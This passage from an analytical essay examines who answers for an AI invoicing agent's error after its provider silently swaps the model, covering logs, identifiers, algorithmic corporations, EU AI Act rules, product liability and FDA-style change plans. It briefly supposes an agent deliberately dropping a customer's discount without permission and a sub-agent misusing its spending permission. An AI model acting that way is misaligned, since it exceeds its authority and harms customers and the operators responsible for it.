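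| The exact model version and its settings | Provider, and the firm if it logged them | Whether A or B wrote the invoice |
| A working copy of each model | Provider | How often each one makes this mistake |

Agents should in principle be easier to investigate than people, because developers can design them to record their own activity automatically (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025). But somebody has to keep the records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that a company running a model can see all its inputs and outputs, while a tool's supplier sees only the requests to its own tool. Some business customers also buy model access on terms that forbid the provider to keep logs, though Google's version allowed it to keep them for 72 hours when Chan and colleagues wrote. Under terms like these, the firm would hold the only copy by November 30.

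The agent's notes are also easy to lose, because the agent may have rewritten them many times in three weeks. A dated record of model versions, with a receipt for each job, would show whether A or B wrote the invoice, as long as the provider reported the version. Without that record, the firm knows only that the agent's name moved from A to B on the day of the invoice.

Even with every record, replaying the job may not reproduce the mistake, because an agent's actions vary from run to run, sometimes materially, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes. Suppose model B leaves out this discount in 5% of runs. All twenty of twenty replays would be correct about 36% of the time, so twenty correct invoices wouldn't rule out model B as the source of the mistake. The firm would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

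Replays can also suggest which model was responsible. If A makes the mistake in 1% of runs, and the invoice was equally likely to have come from either model, the probability that B wrote it is:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 83%

That is enough to justify rechecking all of B's invoices, but rather thin evidence for a claim against the provider.

If the provider has retired both models, nobody can measure their error rates to find out which was more likely to fail. The firm can still look for a pattern in its old invoices. Suppose it made no discount errors in 200 comparable invoices before November 9, and four in the 40 it sent from then until it switched to model C. If nothing had changed, the chance of all four errors falling among those 40 would be about one in 1,500. The firm could be fairly confident that something changed around November 9, but it couldn't rule out an edit to the agent's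 instructions that day unless it had saved those too.

### Four possible causes

Suppose the firm is lucky and can still run both models. It finds that model A had written "usual terms, see March" in its notes, meaning the 10% discount agreed in March. On November 9, the customer asked for "usual terms". Model A nearly always took this to mean the discount, but model B sometimes took it to mean the list price. The firm replays the job, changing one thing at a time.

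| Replay | Wrong invoices in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Model B with the original notes and message | 50 |
| Model A with the original notes and message | 10 |
| Model B with notes that say "10% off every order" | 8 |
| Model B with a message that asks for the 10% discount | 9 |

Most of the errors would not have happened if the provider had left the model alone, the firm had kept clearer notes, or the customer had written a clearer message. So even a perfect reconstruction of events may not identify a single culprit. Deciding who should pay also requires judging what each party controlled and could reasonably have been expected to do.

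The firm is responsible for its choice of model because it picked a name whose underlying model was designed to change, when it could have used a fixed version. Its responsibility would be even clearer if the firm itself had switched to B to save money.

The provider made the update, but the customer has no dealings with the provider and can reasonably expect the firm to pay. Whether the firm can recover the money depends on its contract and on what the provider promised. The firm's case is weak here because the name came with a warning that the model would change. It would be much stronger if the provider had broken a guarantee to keep the version fixed, such as the one Anthropic gives for its model IDs.

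The misread notes are also mostly the firm's responsibility, because it stores them and decides which models may use them. Goyal and Ray advise testing a new model on old memory before a swap, and a firm has little excuse for skipping this test when the swap is planned. But it can't run the test in advance if it only learns of an update afterwards.

A customer would normally be responsible for unclear instructions, but this one had used the same two words for months and received the discount each time. Only someone who knew about the new model would have thought to ask for the discount explicitly. If the firm had announced the change and asked customers to restate any special terms, it could more fairly ask this customer to share the loss.

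Instructions also determine what the agent is allowed to do. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) suggests that liability may be the most compelling reason to identify agents, but warns that knowing which software made a request is very little help in deciding whether to allow it. If the agent had deliberately dropped the discount, for example because the customer paid late, the firm would need to know whether anyone had given it permission to do that, which a log of model versions wouldn't show.

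### The operator who could not have known

It can seem unfair to blame a firm for a change its provider made without telling it. A small firm that depends on a large provider may already be what Hu and colleagues call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system it barely controls. Arbel and colleagues argue, on economic grounds, that making a person pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent deters nothing.

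The bookkeeping firm is not a very sympathetic case, since it chose a model name that can point to different versions over time. A firm that pays for a fixed version, keeps logs and tests the agent every week is more sympathetic, and it could still easily miss a change. If an update introduces a mistake in one job out of 100, a weekly test of 20 invoices will miss it 82% of the time.

Even so, the firm was better able than the customer to prevent the mistake, and the customer loses the money if the firm doesn't pay. The firm also chose the provider and can spread the cost of occasional refunds across its fees. It seems reasonable for the firm to pay the customer whether or not it was at fault. A marketplace that scores conduct separately could leave the firm's conduct score unchanged if the firm had taken sensible precautions and corrected the invoice promptly.

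The loss should not always fall on the firm alone, though, because a provider that never pays for the damage its updates cause has less reason to announce them. To recover anything from the provider, the firm has to show that the provider's change caused the error. A silent change hurts the firm most at this point, because the firm may be unable to prove which model it was using. The customer can still find the firm through the identifier, so a firm without that proof will probably pay for its provider's mistakes as well as its own.

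### What to attach to an identifier

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that would preserve some of this evidence. It compares an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history. Each ID would cover one "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. Part of the ID would be shared by every instance of the system, and part would be unique to that instance.

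Chan and colleagues suggest attaching three things to an AI instance's ID: documentation of the system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created it or that it created. In one example, an agent starts several sub-agents to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with the call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues say the police could perhaps trace the calls by other means, but that IDs would save time.

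Hu and colleagues object that such an identifier names only the container. They say that an aircraft's owner has to recertify it after a modification, while an agent's configuration can change silently. *IDs for AI Systems* partly anticipates this objection in a footnote saying that the system's ID should change whenever its underlying model does. If the provider had followed that rule on November 9, the ID on the invoice would have shown whether A or B wrote it.

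However, the rule depends on the provider's diligence. Chan and colleagues point out that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's published documentation. An investigator following a link from the ID would have found a description of an older model. They also warn that an attacker could pass off one agent as another, so an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

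Chan and colleagues mostly discuss companies that run a model and serve it directly to users. They leave for later work the longer chains in which one company runs a model, another builds a product on it, and a third party uses the product. The bookkeeping firm is in the middle of such a chain, so it would have to pass the provider's ID on to its customers and add its own record of the instructions, tools and notes.

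*Visibility into AI Agents* describes a fuller set of attachments, which would help fill that gap. They cover the system (its test results, past incidents and components), the agent (its goal, tools, permissions and expected lifetime) and the people and companies involved, including the user, the developers and whoever supplies the computers. The paper also recommends activity logs, which could note changes to the model's weights. Investigators may need these logs long after an agent has stopped running, and may have to combine the logs of two agents if one continues the other's work. After a model swap, they would need to combine the logs from before and after the change, since B's mistake came partly from a note that A had written.

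More detailed logs are also more intrusive. The invoicing agent's logs would reveal its customers' prices and trading partners, and a personal assistant's could reveal much of its user's life. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest collecting more information only where an agent could do more harm. A small firm might reasonably keep full logs for a few months and keep only version records after that.

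*Binding Agent ID* (2025) would go further and use cryptography to link the operator, the agent's configuration and a record of what it ran. It notes that an ordinary cryptographic key proves neither who the operator is nor that the agent's code is unchanged. Like attestation, this scheme would need the provider's cooperation if the firm used a closed model.

### When a company run by AI answers for the agent

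Records matter less if somebody will always pay damages. Arbel and colleagues propose a way to ensure this, which starts by distinguishing thin from thick identity. Thin identity connects each action by an AI to a responsible human. Thick identity singles out the AI agents themselves, as lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize them.

They argue that thin identity is not enough because the humans may be bankrupt or out of reach, and even careful ones can't foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes. They compare this to a legal system that could punish only Walmart when a Walmart employee committed murder.

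Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It can own property, make contracts and be sued. It would work as follows:

1. The owner registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it.
2. An AI manager receives a private cryptographic key, which lets it act for the A-corp.
3. The manager issues limited permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to spend up to $100.
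4. Anyone dealing with the A-corp checks its signature against a public registry.
5. The law treats every signed action as the A-corp's own, even if a sub-agent misused its permission.

After an accident, an investigator would trace the signature to the A-corp and its owner. As with an ordinary company, the owner could normally lose only what they had invested, but courts could make them pay more in cases such as fraud or a seriously underfunded A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will eventually have to require A-corps for agents that deal with the public, because some operators will prefer to stay anonymous.

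If an A-corp had sent the wrong invoice, the customer could claim $1,200 from it without knowing anything about models A, B and C. Arbel and colleagues say that puzzles about AI identity would become "legally irrelevant". They are right about this refund, as long as the A-corp has the money. If it had only $500, the customer would be $700 short unless a court made the owner pay.

The model's identity still matters for other purposes. A signature shows which key approved the invoice, but not which model was using the key or why it left out the discount. The owner's personal responsibility can also depend on those facts. Arbel and colleagues want owners to answer for harm they could reasonably have prevented, and a court can't judge whether they could have prevented it without some idea of what went wrong.

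Silent changes are also a problem for thick identity. Arbel and colleagues expect an AI manager to guard its key and share it only with systems it trusts, because it needs the A-corp's money and computing power to pursue its goals. But when a provider updates the model, the new model gets the key whether or not the old model trusts it. Arbel and colleagues use imaginary twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why penalties have to reach the right agent. If Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't deter Betty. Similarly, a fine on November 30 would fall on an A-corp run by model C for something that model A or B did.

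Arbel and colleagues could reply that C also needs the A-corp's money, so the fine gives it a reason to be careful, and that badly run A-corps will eventually go bankrupt. This may work over many years and many A-corps, but only if each new model responds to the threat of losing money much as the last one did. Even then, bankruptcy removes a bad A-corp only after customers have suffered. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation of how models respond to legal penalties, but their argument that A-corps would develop stable goals is theoretical.

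Their scheme would be more useful after a model swap if the public registry, which could already record what each key may do, also recorded which model uses it. If operators had to issue a new key at every swap, a single signature would identify both the accountable owner and the model the operator had declared. The provider would still have to tell the operator when it changed the model.

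## How product law and certification treat a changed system

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and other products have long had to decide whether an approval survives a change to the product. A marketplace faces much the same decision when it sets a rule for whether an agent's score carries over to a new model. Regulators usually ask whether the change stays within what they approved, and rarely treat a changed product as automatically new or the same.

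### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Invoicing is not a high-risk use, so the bookkeeping firm could replace its agent's model every week without triggering the Act's rules on modified systems. Those rules would matter if the firm started serving private customers and had the agent rate their creditworthiness before letting them pay in instalments, because rating individuals' credit is a high-risk use.

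Before supplying a high-risk system, the firm would have to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, the firm does the assessment itself, without an outside body.

The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market that the company did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the company assessed the system.

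According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will continue to use it. There is an exception for systems that keep learning after release, whose changes are not substantial if the company determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exception fits a model swap badly, because a replacement model has not learned anything from the agent's work. The company would do better to rely on the definition of a substantial modification, which excludes changes foreseen in the initial assessment.

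It is unsettled whether replacing a model counts as a substantial modification. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. A new model would probably alter an agent's decisions more than a new operating system would. But recitals only help to interpret the law, and whether a change "may" affect compliance is a looser test than the one in the Act's definition of substantial modification.

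Schnurr discusses a recruitment tool whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Even so, Schnurr says only that this may be a substantial modification, depending on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. The Commission announced plans for guidelines on substantial modification in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and Schnurr wants those guidelines to cover this case.

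Until then, the best guide is probably the EU's older product law, which the Act's definition draws on. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to that law treats a modified product as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. The manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects the modification did not affect. By this standard, a new model that wrongly refused credit to many more older customers would need a new assessment. If the new model made the same decisions as the old one across a thorough set of test cases, the firm could reasonably argue that the modification was not substantial.

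The firm also has some control over whether a new model counts as an unforeseen change. If its initial assessment covers only model A, every other model does, but if it covers any model that passes a stated set of tests, many swaps are already included. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice. It is also a weakness, because a firm that assesses itself can choose easy tests and then install almost any model.

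### Modifiers, model suppliers and logs

Suppose a lender buys the credit-rating agent from the bookkeeping firm and then replaces its model. The firm is at first the agent's "provider", which under the Act is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the lender takes over that role and its duties if the replacement is a substantial modification. It would also take them over if it put its own name on the agent, unless a contract assigned the duties differently.

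The firm would then no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the lender comply. Amendments made in 2026 specify that this help includes providing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But Schnurr notes that the lender does not appear to have any direct duty to tell the firm about the swap. The firm could therefore go on describing an agent that the lender had already changed.

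Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply, and the 2026 amendments let authorities fine companies that break this rule. The article does not mention advance notice of model updates, but a provider could argue that it needs notice because it cannot reassess its agent after a change it does not know about. If accepted, this argument would give operators a legal basis for demanding notice, which they now get only if the model supplier chooses to offer it.

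Different rules apply if the firm fine-tunes a general-purpose model (trains it further on the firm's own data). Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, only some modifications make a company the provider of the resulting model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not settle who must ensure that smaller modifications comply. A fine-tuned model's documentation could therefore describe only the original model.

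The Act's logging duties would help investigators. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including events that help to identify a substantial modification. Providers and business users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 does not specifically require logs to name the model version, though a model swap would be hard to spot from a log that omits it.

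These high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For now, the bookkeeping firm has a much simpler duty under Article 50, which since August 2026 has required companies to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The firm's customers are entitled to know that an AI system is writing to them, but not which model it uses.

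The regulation also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start, until their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private lender could therefore use a credit-rating agent from November 2027 for years without meeting the new requirements. If a model swap counts as a significant design change, the lender has a reason to keep an old model even when a safer one is available.

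### Liability for a product that keeps changing

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers much more than the high-risk rules because it treats software in general as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A person who suffers harm must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

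The directive would not help the customer who overpaid by $1,200. It entitles individuals to compensation for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. That customer would still have to rely on the contract with the firm.

Suppose instead that the agent also files documents for private customers, and after a model swap it deletes one customer's family photographs. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Updates by another company count if the manufacturer authorised or consented to them. A firm that uses a model name designed to point to new versions has arguably consented to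 each one. The customer could probably also claim against the model provider, as the maker of a component, by showing that the model itself was defective.

The directive adopts product safety law's threshold for substantial modification where one exists. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is liable as a manufacturer. The modification also restarts the period, normally ten years, after which claims expire.

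This could matter as early as December 11, 2026, when OpenAI shuts down the GPT-5 snapshot. The directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied at the time of the modification. An agent on the market since 2025 could therefore come under the new directive because its operator had to replace the model, if the replacement is substantial, even if the agent keeps its name.

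### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise future changes at the same time as the device, through a predetermined change control plan. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission.

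The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. **A description of the modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
2. **A modification protocol.** It explains what data it will use, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how the update will reach users.
3. **An impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

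For software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, the plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model on scans from more hospitals and release the new version, provided that it detects at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans not used in training. Extending the software to look for tumours as well would fall outside the plan because it would change the device's intended use. The normal rules apply to any change that the plan does not describe, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

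A marketplace could apply the medical-device method to the invoicing agent. The firm might declare in advance that it will move only to newer releases in the same model line, keep the agent's instructions and tools, and announce each swap. Each new model would have to pass the marketplace's test of 100 new invoices. It is better to agree on the test before the swap, so that the firm cannot choose one it already knows its new model will pass.

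Another US rule is worth copying. Manufacturers often get a new medical device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare theirs with the version the FDA originally authorised. Suppose a marketplace required each new model to score within one percentage point of its predecessor. The invoicing agent could then fall from 97% to 92% over five swaps, even though every model passed. If every model had to score within one point of the original 97%, the agent could not fall below 96%, barring errors in the tests.

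A firm that uses a closed model could not write a full plan of the kind the FDA expects, because it doesn't know the model provider's training data or methods. It could commit only to testing the results. Such testing may be enough for invoices, where an accountant can work out the right answer, but it protects much less against rare and dangerous failures.

### Aircraft and their tail numbers

Aviation regulators separate an aircraft's identity from its approval. The tail number identifies one aircraft and can be used to look up its registered owner. In the United States, a type certificate covers the design and an airworthiness certificate covers the individual aircraft. If the owner fits a different type of engine, the aircraft keeps its tail number, but the modification needs separate approval.

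The amount of scrutiny depends on the change. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole design, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate. Mechanics record their work on each aircraft, and an authorised person signs it off before the aircraft flies again.

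This supports Chan and colleagues' comparison of an agent's identifier to an aircraft's tail number, at least for finding the operator and the agent's history. But a tail number is not evidence that the aircraft is safe to fly. The invoicing agent's marketplace page conflates identity with reliability by showing a name that stays the same through every model change beside a score that customers read as a forecast.

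Hu and colleagues' objection that agents can change silently has some force, because a new model, unlike a new engine, leaves no physical trace. But aircraft also run on software that passengers cannot see. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the FAA required new flight-control software, among other changes, before the aircraft could return to service. The aircraft did not need new tail numbers.

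The bigger difference is who controls the software. An airline knows which version each aircraft carries, an inspector can check it, and a supplier may not replace it without approval. Attestation could provide similar evidence for an agent, but only the provider can supply it for a closed model. An operator can also run a thousand copies of an agent under one identifier, whereas a tail number belongs to a single aircraft.

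### Where agents fit the pattern badly

Under all these regimes, a product can keep its name while its approval covers only certain changes. The table shows how three of the tests would apply to the invoicing agent if each regime covered it. It assumes that the firm's initial assessment covered only invoicing with model A, and that the plan allows newer releases in the same line that pass the 100-invoice test.

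| Change | AI Act | Product Liability Directive | FDA-style plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newer release that is equally accurate | Unsettled, but probably not substantial | Probably not substantial | Allowed |
| A cheap model that gets 80% right | Probably substantial | Probably substantial | Not allowed |
| The same model, now also giving tax advice | Substantial, because the purpose has changed | Substantial if it adds a risk | Not allowed |
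| A model provider's fix to how the model reads images | Probably not substantial | Probably not substantial | Not covered unless the plan lists it |

Agents change far more often than most of the products regulators designed these tests for. If an agent used chat-latest, its model could be replaced before a review lasting several months was finished. Reviewing only large changes would save time but let small ones add up. Schnurr suggests that regulators could leave routine updates alone but periodically check whether a series of them amounts to a substantial modification. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series containing Schnurr's paper, and companies like these would benefit from a light approach to updates. The proposal is still sensible, as long as the check compares the agent with the version the company first assessed.

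There are also few agreed tests. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI was available. That standard covers how a company manages quality, so it would not give the firm a limit on wrong invoices. A marketplace can set its own limit for invoicing, but setting limits for a general assistant that both books travel and drafts contracts is much harder. Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems lack an initial assessment to measure a change against.

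Updating one agent can also affect others that rely on it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide when to sound an alarm. The vendor of the first system updates it within an approved plan and makes it more accurate. The alarm system, though unchanged, may then perform worse because the ratings it receives now mean something slightly different. The invoicing agent could have the same problem if it used another company's agent to read delivery notes. Draft Commission guidelines would at least stop companies from avoiding the high-risk rules by dividing a task among agents. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

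The hardest problem is that the operator may not control the change. A device manufacturer with an FDA plan tests a new version before deciding whether to release it. If the bookkeeping firm uses chat-latest, OpenAI makes that decision, and the agent may have sent hundreds of invoices using the new version before the firm first tests it. A marketplace could therefore reasonably offer advance approval only to agents that use fixed model versions, and require operators to start testing replacements well before those versions are retired.
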